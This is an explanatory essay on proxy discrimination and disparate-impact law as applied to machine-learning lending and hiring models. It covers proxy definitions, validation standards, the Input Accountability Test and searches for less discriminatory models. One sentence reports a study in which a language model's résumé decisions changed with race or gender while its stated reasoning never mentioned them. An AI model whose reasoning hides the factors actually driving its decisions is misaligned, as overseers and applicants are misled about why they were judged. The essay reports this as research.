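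For example, women tend to drive more safely than men. A car insurer's model that lacks a better measure of careful driving might give weight to part-time work because more women than men work part-time. This would be proxy discrimination under the definition, even if nobody at the insurer intended it. The definition excludes features that merely correlate with a trait. If education improves applicants' vocabulary and also makes them less religious, a hiring model that rewards vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary's predictive power comes from education.

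An example in Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests a way to tell the difference. A bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, because they had only been proxies for divorce. An auditor could do the same with a learned representation by retraining the head with the protected trait as an extra input, purely as a test. If the new head gives little weight to the direction that encodes the trait, the original head had probably been using that direction as a substitute for the trait.

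Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that writers use the term for several different relationships:

| Relationship | What it means in a lending model |
|---|---|
| Capacity | A feature reveals the trait |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the score |
| Target unused | The model does not use the trait itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores are associated with the trait |
| Consequential use | Using the feature causes that association |
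| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it reveals the trait |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because the trait is unavailable |

Datta and colleagues require capacity and use, while Prince and Schwarcz require capacity-induced use. Tschantz doesn't choose a single correct definition, but the distinctions help an auditor decide what to test. A probe measures capacity, and an intervention on a finished model measures use. To learn why the model came to use a feature, the auditor usually has to retrain it under different conditions, which may be possible only for the developer.

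Weerts and colleagues argue that capacity and use together can amount to direct discrimination under UK and EU law. Courts expect a near-certain connection between proxy and trait, which they call an "inextricable link." Pregnancy and sex have such a link, and so do marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples can't marry. The proxy must also have a significant influence on the unfavorable decision, though it need not be the main cause, and it must be a reason for the decision rather than just part of the background. In one UK case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakup, not her sex.

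A company can't usually defend direct discrimination by showing a good business reason for it. The EU's highest court ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims. If a claimant proves that a lender's model uses a proxy inextricably linked to a protected trait, and that the proxy significantly lowered the claimant's score, the lender probably can't defend itself by showing that the model is accurate.

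The link would be difficult to prove for learned features, because even a probe that identifies most applicants' sex makes mistakes. But the link need not hold for the whole group, so a claimant might point to a region of the representation that contains only women. It is also unclear how complicated a combination of features the courts would accept as a proxy.

In the United States, the same evidence would usually support only a disparate-impact claim, because disparate treatment generally depends on intent. Intent still separates lawful from unlawful use of a proxy, even though the Supreme Court said in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." In Fagan's example, a college penalizes a combination of high test scores and volunteer work. This is unlawful if the aim is to admit fewer East Asian students, but the college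 may consider the same combination for another purpose, subject to disparate-impact rules.

When training finds the proxy, there may be nobody who intended to discriminate. The optimizer only reduces prediction error. The developer of the backbone may not know that a lender will use it, and the lender's own modelers may never have had data on race. A plaintiff's best case would be against a manager who received an audit showing proxy use and deployed the model anyway. Even then, knowing about a proxy is different from choosing a model because of it. The inference of intent would be stronger if the proxy added little accuracy. Fagan asks how a decision-maker could innocently use a variable that conspicuously tracks race but does little for a lawful goal.

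A rule that held lenders liable only if they knew their model used a proxy would give them a reason not to run these tests. Direct discrimination, as Weerts and colleagues describe it, avoids that problem because a company that never looked for the proxy would be just as liable.

A plaintiff could argue that an employer's model classifies people explicitly if it infers their sex internally and uses it to adjust their scores. The employer would reply that no person created the classification. A language model's written reasoning may not help the plaintiff. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

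### Legitimate predictors also correlate with protected traits

A lender accused of proxy use can reply that nearly everything useful about an applicant correlates with some protected trait. Fagan notes that race correlates strongly with parental income and health as well as ZIP code. Any model that uses income may therefore contain a component that counts as both associated with race and influential, especially at the low thresholds that Yeom and colleagues recommend. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.22.

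Datta and colleagues, who devised tests of this kind, leave it to human judges to decide whether each proxy is acceptable. In a model of Japanese credit decisions, they found that unemployment was more closely associated with sex than the final decision was, but they thought a lender might be able to justify using unemployment.

Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one variable in advance. They tried this on a linear approximation of a Chicago police model that rated people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Once they exempted gang membership, every remaining component's association with race was below 0.033. But in the model of community crime rates, exempting any one variable made little difference because other variables contained much the same information.

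Exemptions are harder to apply to a learned representation because an exemption starts with a variable that somebody can name. A lender could calculate income and debt from the bank transactions, compare applicants who are alike on both, and test whether the direction that encodes race still affects their scores. If it has no effect, income and debt probably explain the earlier result. If the effect persists, the direction may carry information about race itself or about another predictor of repayment that the lender has not identified.

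## What must a business justify when no one chose the features?

A lender may discover that part of its model correlates with both race and repayment but not know what that part measures. Once an applicant proves a disparate impact, the lender still has to justify the model. Courts and agencies developed the justification standards for height rules, written tests and lists of credit variables, and worded them differently for jobs, loans and housing.

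### The standards for jobs, loans and housing

In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) calls the employment standard, "job related" and "consistent with business necessity," ambiguous and hard to apply consistently. *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about prison guards in Alabama, suggests how demanding it can be. The state argued that its minimum height and weight were related to the strength guards needed. The Supreme Court accepted that the job might require strength, but the state had no evidence linking its minimums to the amount of strength required. If strength mattered, the Court said, the state could adopt and validate a test that measured it directly.

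In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out a standard that required each variable in a credit score to be statistically related to loan performance and to have "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness." Months since the last late payment would meet both conditions. One number in a 512-number learned representation could easily meet the first but not the second.

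The housing standard applies to a policy and doesn't mention variables, so a court could in principle evaluate a whole model at once.

### Validating a test

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) give the most detailed official account of what an employer must prove. The EEOC adopted them jointly with three other agencies, and the government now plans to rescind them. They require employers to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact, and they allow three ways of validating it.

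In criterion validation, an employer compares people's scores with a measure of their job performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. A model with learned features can undergo this as easily as any other, because the comparison involves only its scores. The standard is also easy to meet with a large dataset. The guidelines generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and for n employees, a correlation is significant once it exceeds about

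1.96 / √n

With 100 employees, a score needs a correlation of about 0.20 with performance to be statistically significant. With 10,000, it needs a correlation of only 0.02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts ask whether a correlation is reasonable evidence instead of whether it is significant, and that employers base validity on the important functions of the job, identified through a job analysis.

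Content validation applies when the test resembles the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Résumés and bank records are not samples of work, so models that score them can't be validated this way. If an employer asks programmers to fix real bugs and a learned model grades the results, the exercise could have content validity, but the employer would still need evidence that the model grades the results correctly.

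In construct validation, the employer identifies a characteristic that the job requires, such as patience with customers, and shows that the test measures it. The Code of Federal Regulations calls for empirical evidence that the test is related to the characteristic and that the characteristic is related to important work. It describes gathering this evidence as "an extensive and arduous effort." An employer could attempt construct validation for a model's final score, by checking whether the score agrees with other measures of patience, but not for an unnamed coordinate such as column 213. Developers usually train a model to predict an outcome, so most employers will use criterion validation instead.

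### Is an accurate prediction enough?

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned that the doctrine might let employers win on accuracy alone, since on their reading a business can defend a model by showing that it predicts future employment outcomes. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues point out that an employer with the most accurate available model would also win at the last step, because nobody could offer an alternative that predicted equally well.

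This result has some merit. Accuracy can be measured, and the measurement doesn't depend on how persuasive the employer's explanation is. Duke Power had an understandable reason for its diploma rule but no evidence for it. A lender limited to predictors that people already understand might also have to ignore records that would help applicants with no credit history.

Kim objects that if "job related" means "correlated with job performance," a model built by searching for such correlations meets the standard by definition. This is slightly too strong, because a model that fits past employees can fail to predict how new applicants will perform. But an employer wouldn't want a model that fails this way, so the standard would rarely require anything the employer wouldn't do for its own benefit.

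The more accurate of two tests can also be the more discriminatory. Bartlett and colleagues imagine an employer whose staff must regularly lift 40 pounds. It asks applicants to lift 70 pounds once, which predicts with 90% accuracy who can do the job, but the capable applicants who fail are disproportionately women. A 50-pound test is 85% accurate and has no disparate impact. If the employer has to consider only alternatives at least as accurate as its own test, it can keep the 70-pound test.

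In 2019 HUD came close to writing the accuracy standard into housing law. Under its proposed rule, a defendant could defeat a claim about a model by identifying the inputs and showing that they "are not substitutes for a protected characteristic" and that the model predicted risk or served another valid objective. Bartlett and colleagues objected that the proposal required no particular level of accuracy. They thought it might even permit redlining if default rates were slightly higher in minority neighborhoods, although a court could well have treated such a neighborhood as a substitute for race. The proposal left a bigger gap for learned features, because a lender whose representation spreads a marker of race over 100 numbers could have listed every one of them and truthfully said that none was a close substitute.

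HUD left the provision on models out of its final rule in September 2020 but kept a more general defense for policies that predict a legitimate outcome. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD restored its 2013 rule.

### Explaining why the model works

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, made their case in the form of a fictional court opinion, set in the animal city of the film *Zootopia*. The police department trains a model on its personnel files to predict each applicant's future performance rating. The model never receives an applicant's species, but it hires almost exclusively carnivores, and nobody can explain how it works. The opinion gives four officers as representative of the data:

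| Officer | Type | Performance rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average, since the two officers who scored 100 have an average rating of 100 and the two who scored 150 average 150. The correlation between score and rating is about 0.45, which would look respectable in a validation study. But the score only indicates whether an officer eats meat. With its initial cutoff of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

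Grimmelmann and Westreich would therefore require the employer to show that a model with a disparate impact does more than identify a protected group whose members happen to have lower ratings. The employer could do this by explaining how the model's inputs relate to the work. In the opinion's example, officers who like a certain up-tempo song score higher. The department might defend this with evidence that such songs motivate officers to exercise, and that fitter officers catch more suspects. The fictional court doesn't strictly require a causal account, but it refuses to accept an "incomprehensible model" as a business necessity and rejects the guidelines' suggestion that statistics alone can be enough. It places the burden on the employer mainly because the employer, unlike an applicant, has the data and the model.

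Kim reaches a similar position. She would make employers prove that a model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful," and would not let a correlation justify a model that nobody can interpret. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the computer's default. Some unobserved trait may explain both, or the pattern may be a coincidence. If people know that a model relies on browser choice, they can at least argue about whether it should. In return, Kim would let employers defend themselves by showing that the whole selection process has no disparity, which the Supreme Court rejected as a defense in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

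Neither proposal is current law. According to a review of the Zootopia opinion on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, the missing explanation is not a factor in existing disparate-impact analysis, under which the correlation would seem to be enough.

Deciding what would count as an explanation is harder. People can invent a plausible story for almost any correlation, so an employer would need evidence that tests its story, such as the evidence about music and exercise. A lender might claim that one direction in a learned representation measures how steady an applicant's income is. It could check whether the direction tracks steadiness calculated from the bank records, and whether editing the direction changes scores as the lender's claim implies. These checks would explain only one direction, and a prediction head may use hundreds.

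An employer can also run a simple check that doesn't require an explanation, which is to calculate the correlation between score and performance separately within each group. In Zootopia this can't be done, because all herbivores get the same score, and so do all carnivores. A model that predicts performance within every group does more than identify groups. But it could still add a penalty for one group, and the within-group correlations would not reveal it.

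### The Input Accountability Test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, offer a statistical test for such penalties. They accept that groups may differ in the "target", a quality the business legitimately needs, such as strength or creditworthiness. But they object to an input that disadvantages a group by more than that difference can explain.

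The test has two steps. An auditor regresses the input on the target, which divides the input into a part that the target predicts and a remainder:

input = α × target + remainder

The auditor then checks whether the remainder correlates with the protected trait. If it does, the business must drop the input. Bartlett and colleagues reject adding sex to the model as a correction, because scoring people differently by sex is disparate treatment.

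They illustrate the idea with twelve applicants to be prison guards, of whom four men and two women are strong enough for the job. The prison can use either a height rule or a measurement of muscle mass:

| | Strong enough: men (4) | Strong enough: women (2) | Too weak: men (2) | Too weak: women (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the height rule | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meet the muscle rule | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

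Under both rules, four of the six strong applicants and two of the six weak ones pass. A regression on strength alone therefore predicts pass rates of 67% for strong applicants and 33% for weak ones, which average to about 56% for men and 44% for women. Under the height rule, every man passes and no woman does. The remainder therefore averages +44 percentage points for men and −44 for women, so the height rule fails the test.

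Bartlett and colleagues would allow the muscle rule because it makes the same number of mistakes about each sex, even though it would pass men at twice the rate of women, since more of the men are strong. However, the rule rejects one of the two strong women and only one of the four strong men, and the remainder still averages +11 points for men and −11 for women. A difference of that size could easily be chance among twelve people, but among 12,000 people in the same proportions it would be highly significant, and the rule would fail. Bartlett and colleagues recognize that nearly everything is significant in a massive dataset, and that an auditor needs another way to decide how much correlation is too much.

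The test may reduce the accuracy of a lender's model only slightly when the model's inputs have names. Bartlett and colleagues applied it to credit data and reported that a measure of the model's fit fell from 0.108 to 0.1054.

Like variable review, the test depends on the choice of axes when applied to one coordinate of a representation at a time. In the example of the 100 features, only the marker fails before rotation. After rotation, regressing any one feature on ability to repay leaves a remainder whose correlation with group membership is about 0.1, so either all 100 pass or all 100 fail. If they fail, the lender has to discard the entire representation, including its information about ability to repay.

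Testing the final score removes this problem. In both the original and rotated models, regressing the score on ability to repay leaves a residual that is perfectly correlated with group membership. But the lender can't respond by excluding the input that failed, because that input is now the whole model.

There is a more serious problem, which comes from running the regression on a prediction. The test suits an input like height, which partly reflects strength. A score is a best guess about the target, and best guesses vary less than the outcomes they predict. Suppose a score is correct on average for each group and at every level, and let R² be the share of the variation in repayment that it predicts. Regressing the score on actual repayment then gives a slope of R², and so

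gap in the remainder = (1 − R²) × gap in actual repayment

Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another repay, and R² is 0.10. The regression then attributes only two points of the 20-point gap in scores to repayment. The other 18 points are unexplained, so the score fails the test even though it predicted both groups' repayment rates exactly. Any imperfect score of this kind will fail whenever the groups' repayment rates differ.

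The failure reflects the harm that Bartlett and colleagues want to prevent, since members of the first group who would repay tend to get lower scores than others who would repay. But to pass, the lender would have to predict nearly equal repayment rates for groups whose rates are 20 points apart. A court that adopted the test for scores would reject accuracy within groups as a defense, and *Dothard* doesn't clearly go that far.

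Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a different test of the final score. The score passes if it predicts the intended outcome significantly better than it predicts a trait it should not be measuring, such as race. If an outcome, such as success in college, has several reasonable measures, the score must predict all of them better than it predicts the trait. The Zootopia model would fail because it identifies carnivores perfectly and good officers poorly. In an admissions example, a model predicted success significantly better than it predicted gender, but not significantly better than it predicted race.

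Coston's test works without naming the features, and its result doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But the test is lenient, because a score could pass by predicting repayment a little better than race and still penalize one race heavily. A score can also fail because the intended outcome is hard to predict, even if it makes no use of the trait. Coston recommends that developers whose score fails revisit how they formulated the problem, including their choice of data and whether the task is suitable for prediction at all.

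### What people still choose

A business can give reasons for the choices people made in building and using a model, even if it can't interpret any of the features the model learned. People choose what the model predicts, which records it learns from, which applicants it scores and what score an applicant needs. Nubank's engineers, for example, chose to predict whether payments would be 65 days late. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that using algorithms forces people to be more specific than they would otherwise be, which exposes the tradeoffs they make.

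The best-known example of a bad target comes from health care. The insurer UnitedHealth had an algorithm that estimated how sick patients were, using the cost of care as its measure of sickness, so that hospitals could direct resources to the sickest. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because their care had historically cost less than that of equally ill white patients, as Bartlett and colleagues recount.

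More accurate predictions would not have solved this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 next year and the Black patient's will cost $7,000 because the Black patient receives less care. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. Even if its model predicts both costs perfectly, the hospital will offer extra help only to the white patient.

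Reviewing the inputs would not have solved the problem either, whether people chose them or a network learned them. The Input Accountability Test would approve any input that tracked cost perfectly, because regressing it on cost would leave no residual. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses errors in the target correlated with race, and they recommend repeating it with other measures. The researchers in the UnitedHealth case found the problem by comparing the scores with data on patients' illnesses. An auditor could do that without inspecting the model. The company would then have to explain why it was reasonable to measure need by cost, and showing that the model predicted cost accurately would not explain that.

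Employers face the same question when they train a model on past hiring decisions or measure productivity by hours in the office. Past decisions may reflect the preferences of whoever made them, and counting hours can penalize women who work more efficiently so they can leave to pick up their children. Repayment is a more defensible target for lenders, but someone still has to decide how late a payment can be before it counts as a failure to repay.

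**Training data and population.** A lender knows who defaulted only among the people it approved. If it rejected most applicants from one neighborhood, its records give little evidence of how the rest would have repaid. A lender that buys a pretrained backbone doesn't choose the pretraining data, but it chooses the backbone and the loan records used to train the head. Kim would make an employer, which has the training records, prove that errors or gaps in them don't bias the results. Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court doubts that an employer has any legitimate interest, apart from convenience, in using too small a dataset.

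A model can also work badly for the people it scores even if it works well for the people in its training data. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions by predicting individuals' futures, because training data rarely match the setting where an organization uses the model. A lender that moves into a new state, or an employer that reuses a model for a different job, should therefore have to validate the model again.

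Courts have been stricter about cutoffs than the accuracy standard would suggest. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), applicants to be transit police had to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, which excluded far more women than men. The authority admitted that officers never had to do this on duty, but said that fitter officers performed better. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the idea that "more is better" and held that a discriminatory cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. When the case returned in 2002, the court upheld the cutoff, saying that the authority could reasonably demand applicants with better than a 5% to 20% chance of success.

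Moving a cutoff can matter as much as changing the model. Suppose the prison in the earlier example could measure strength perfectly on a scale of 0 to 100, and the job required 60. Four of the six men and two of the six women would pass, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.50. If the prison mistakenly required 80, three men and no women would pass.

For a lender, one natural cutoff is the point where a loan stops being profitable:

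highest acceptable chance of default = profit if repaid / (profit if repaid + loss on default)

If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000, the lender breaks even at a 10% chance of default. A lender that rejects everyone above 5% turns away profitable customers, and if this has a disparate impact, the lender should have to say why. It might have limited capital to lend, for instance.

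Often the score has no natural minimum, because an employer with ten vacancies picks the ten highest scorers. Under the EEOC's guidelines, evidence that supports a pass/fail test may not be enough to support ranking if ranking has a greater adverse impact. An employer whose model reliably separates competent applicants from incompetent ones would then need further evidence that an applicant who scores 91 is likely to do better than one who scores 88.

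Good reasons for all these choices would still not complete the defense. In Grimmelmann and Westreich's hypothetical case, nobody disputed the performance rating, the training data or the cutoff, yet the model may still have been selecting carnivores. The employer also needs evidence about the score itself, starting with whether it predicts performance within each group. If it does, the remaining dispute will probably be over whether another model could have predicted performance about as well with a smaller disparity.

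## How is a less discriminatory model found?

Plaintiffs have had little success proposing less discriminatory alternatives. King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, found no Title VII case that a plaintiff had won this way. (Both are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers.) In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin*, rejected applicants for state personnel jobs said Wisconsin could have used multiple-choice questions instead of essays, but offered no supporting data. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles*, firefighter candidates cited the fire chief's testimony that recruits hired earlier under quotas had been just as competent. The court sided with the county, partly because its newer procedure was more cost-efficient.

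Predictive models allow more specific proposals. An expert who has the training records can build an alternative model, run both models on the same applicants, and report the accuracy and disparity of each.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Suppose ten people apply for a loan, five men and five women, and three of each would repay. A model gets eight of the ten right. It wrongly rejects one person who would repay and wrongly approves one who would default. Six people could be the wrongly rejected applicant and four could be the wrongly approved one, so there are 24 ways to make exactly these two mistakes:

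| The two mistakes | Number of ways | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a good woman, approves a bad man | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Rejects a good man, approves a bad woman | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both mistakes concern the same sex | 12 | 3 | 3 |

Women's adverse impact ratio is 0.5 in the first row and 1 in the last. If all the loans are the same size, the lender earns the same amount either way. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but make different individual decisions.

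A lender might not be able to train a model to produce all 24 patterns, because applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions. But real models make thousands of mistakes, and developers can rearrange some of them just by changing the random seed, the set of inputs or the way they fill in missing values. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost always exists. They don't claim that the improvement will be large, and developers have less to rearrange when a model makes few mistakes.

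### Should firms have to search?

Developers who compare candidate models only on accuracy are unlikely to find a less discriminatory one. But they already train and compare many candidates, so Black and colleagues argue that recording each one's disparity as well would add little work. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the computing power to run such a search. Black and colleagues would therefore make a reasonable search part of the company's proof of business necessity, and would have regulators require one before a company uses a model. The company would not have to find the least discriminatory model possible.

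Black and colleagues' main practical example is Upstart, which agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. They report that the monitor explored only some of the possible design choices and still found a model with less disparity and comparable performance. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one company.

The CFPB once held a similar position. In its fair lending report for 2023, the agency said lenders had to develop a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models," according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*. The CFPB has since abandoned disparate impact. Black and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no court had ruled on whether such a duty exists.

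The obvious legal objection is that Title VII requires the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative. King and Wang agree that plaintiffs are badly placed to do this, and they too want employers and developers to lead the search. But they would encourage employers to search voluntarily, while under Black and colleagues' proposal an employer that didn't search could lose the case.

Companies can also object that equally accurate models may not be equally valuable. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. It has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. Both models below are 90% accurate:

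| | Good applicants rejected | Bad applicants approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | $380,000 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | $220,000 |

A lender has a good reason to refuse model B even if its disparity is smaller. Black and colleagues accept this, but reply that multiplicity also exists among models with the same false positive rate or the same overall credit risk. Fewer models meet such a requirement, and each further requirement reduces the number again. Because a company could add requirements until only its own model qualified, Black and colleagues would make it justify its definition of performance and the size of the difference it treats as meaningful. Upstart's monitor warned that a company's search risks becoming "window-dressing" if it insists on practically identical performance.

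Test-set accuracy is a limited measure because the test records usually come from the same pool as the training records, so they contain the same kinds of wrong labels and gaps. Two models can be equally accurate on the test records but perform differently when the applicants or the job change.

### Searching every linear model

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, address the problem of business value by limiting each kind of mistake separately. The false negative rate is the share of good applicants whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of bad applicants whom it approves. Their search is

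minimize the disparity between groups, subject to

new false negative rate ≤ current false negative rate + tolerance

new false positive rate ≤ current false positive rate + tolerance

With both tolerances at zero, model B would fail because it approves more people who default. In the experiments, the disparity is the gap between groups' false negative rates. The method can also minimize the gap in approval rates, which is closer to what the adverse impact ratio measures.

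The search covers linear classifiers, which approve everyone whose weighted sum of inputs is above a cutoff. It solves a mixed-integer program in which the weights can take any value within a range, and a 0-or-1 variable for each applicant records whether the model gets that applicant wrong. Most methods for training fair models replace the exact count of errors with a smooth approximation, which is much faster. But when such a method fails to find a less discriminatory model, nobody can tell whether none exists or the approximation was poor.

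A solver then divides the possible weights into branches and discards a branch once it can prove that nothing in it beats the best model found so far. It tracks the disparity of that best model and a floor that no linear model can get below. When the two are equal, the solver has found the least discriminatory linear model. If this model improves on the lender's, it is an alternative. If it doesn't, or if no linear model satisfies the limits on mistakes, the lender has a certificate that no linear alternative exists. If time runs out when the floor is 4.8 points, a lender whose model has a disparity of 5 points still knows that no linear model could reduce it by more than 0.2.

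Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of starting model and three lending conditions. They trained the starting model on 60% of the records, searched on 20% and kept 20% for a final test. The search reduced the disparity in every audit, and in 14 the solver proved that the disparity could go no lower. In one audit of home-equity borrowers, the gap in wrongful rejections between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3, and on the final test data it fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. A thin file is not a protected trait, but the researchers used it as a stand-in for one.

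Disparity also fell on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits, which the researchers take as evidence that the gains generalize. But in all 12 audits of the home-equity data and a German credit dataset, the alternative approved a larger share of bad applicants on the test data than the starting model did. In one German audit, this share rose from 34% to 62%. The alternative had met the limits when measured on the records used for the search, but a lender that adopted it would have lost money on new applicants. That search had only about 200 people to learn from and 56 inputs to adjust.

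A certificate holds only for linear models on a particular dataset, with a fixed list of features, a fixed outcome to predict and a chosen measure of disparity. Gillis and colleagues say that a nonlinear model or additional features might still produce a less discriminatory alternative. This limitation is tolerable for a lender with twenty specified features, because the list is short and a court can ask what else the lender could reasonably have collected.

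The list is much less stable when the features are learned. A lender could run the search on the 512 numbers that its backbone produces, and the certificate would then cover every linear head on that representation, whichever axes the representation uses. But a different backbone, or the same one after erasure or fine-tuning, would produce different numbers, and the certificate wouldn't cover the new linear heads that these allow. More numbers also make false discoveries easier, just as they let a probe fit random labels.

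### Why a court can't just compare two scores

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example of a false discovery. Suppose a plaintiff has the lender's training records, which show who repaid, and a list of the applicants the lender has scored since. The plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everyone in the training records who repaid, rejects everyone there who defaulted, and approves all of the later applicants. This rule has perfect accuracy on the training records and no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless because it has only memorized the records. A flexible neural network can do much the same thing in a way that is harder to notice.

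Developers guard against this by testing a model on held-out data. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have seen all the records before proposing a model, leaving no held-out data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court should reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants as the current model, with significantly less disparity. They would have the court consider how complicated the proposed model is, since a complicated model is more likely to have memorized its data. Applying the definition therefore takes some judgment, which seems unavoidable.

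A lender might test two models, find no difference between them and pick one arbitrarily. A year of applications might then show that the other would have had less disparity. In a lawsuit meant to decide whether the lender did wrong, Laufer and colleagues would have the court use only the data the lender had when it chose, but they would have it use all the data if the purpose is to improve future decisions. One lawsuit may have both purposes, and Laufer and colleagues don't resolve that conflict.

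### Which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible?

A lender might argue that no fairer model could match its own because the groups really do repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness, or utility, as

utility = share of good applicants approved − λ × share of bad applicants approved

where λ is the weight the lender puts on approving bad applicants. A perfect model has a utility of 1, and its disparity equals the difference in repayment rates. The highest utility possible with equal approval rates is

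U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × difference in repayment rates

Here n₁ is the size of the group that repays more often, n₂ is the size of the other group, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good and bad applicants.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second would repay, and λ is 1. A perfect model would approve 800 and 600. The way to equalize the approval rates with the least loss of utility is to reject 200 good applicants from the first group. That is 200 of the 1,400 good applicants, so utility falls by 0.143 and U* is 0.857. Any model with a utility of 0.857 or less has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no disparity.

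Few real models are good enough to exceed such a limit. On the home-equity data, Gillis and colleagues' starting model approved about 48% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones, for a utility of 0.38. But the formula covers every possible set of decisions, including ones that would require knowing in advance who will repay. It therefore shows that unequal repayment rates don't make a fairer model impossible, but not that a lender could build one from its data.

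Laufer and colleagues prove that finding out whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, even for a company that knows everything about its population, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. A company might therefore argue that the search is too hard, but they also prove that a company with this knowledge can efficiently get as close as it likes to the lowest possible disparity. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a company is safe once only trivial improvements remain.

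They call both limits weak because the limit on accuracy rarely applies to models as inaccurate as real ones, and the limit on computation concerns only the exact optimum. Their second result is less reassuring in practice, because real companies have samples of past applicants instead of full knowledge of the population. They note that other work offers approximate methods for working with samples.

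They also tried about the simplest search possible. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data or with different random seeds, then picked the version with the least disparity on an evaluation set and measured it on separate test data. Compared with the average candidate, these were the changes on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000:

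| Model and method | Change in disparity (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |

The random forests became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful, so lowering disparity doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the improvements are small, and none was significant on the German credit data, which has far fewer people and little initial disparity. A lender that only retrains its model with a hundred random seeds learns little about what a more deliberate search would find.

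The search also often failed to select the candidate with the lowest disparity on the test data. For random forests on the Adult data, it selected that candidate only 30–37% of the time. A plaintiff who obtains a lender's records may therefore find that the lender rejected a fairer model, even though it searched in good faith.

### Estimating what a larger model could do

A plaintiff may be unable to train an alternative to a large model. Cen and colleagues propose estimating whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, without having to build one. They look for the Pareto frontier, the curve of the lowest prediction error achievable at each level of disparity. If the contested model lies well above the curve, its developer could have reduced the disparity without increasing the prediction error.

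Their method uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a large model will perform from the results of small ones. They measure error as cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, and disparity as the gap between two groups' average scores. With N for the number of parameters in the model and D for the number of training examples, the formula can be written as

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + C₅ × S

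S = −C₆ log(1 − p) − (1 − C₆) log p + C₆p/(2(1 − p)) + (1 − C₆)(1 − p)/(2p)

p = C₇ − gap

The terms with N and D shrink as the model and its training data grow, which lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, which depends on S. In effect, p is the disadvantaged group's average score, so forcing the gap to be smaller or larger than the data support raises the loss. The seven constants differ between settings, and the plaintiff has to estimate them.

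The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the values of N and D for the contested model. The procedure is to:

1. Train small models to minimize loss plus a penalty on the gap, varying the weight of the penalty.
2. Plot each model's loss and gap on the test data, and trace the lower edge of the points.
3. Repeat with other model and sample sizes if the budget allows.
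4. Fit the seven constants, then put the contested model's N and D into the formula.

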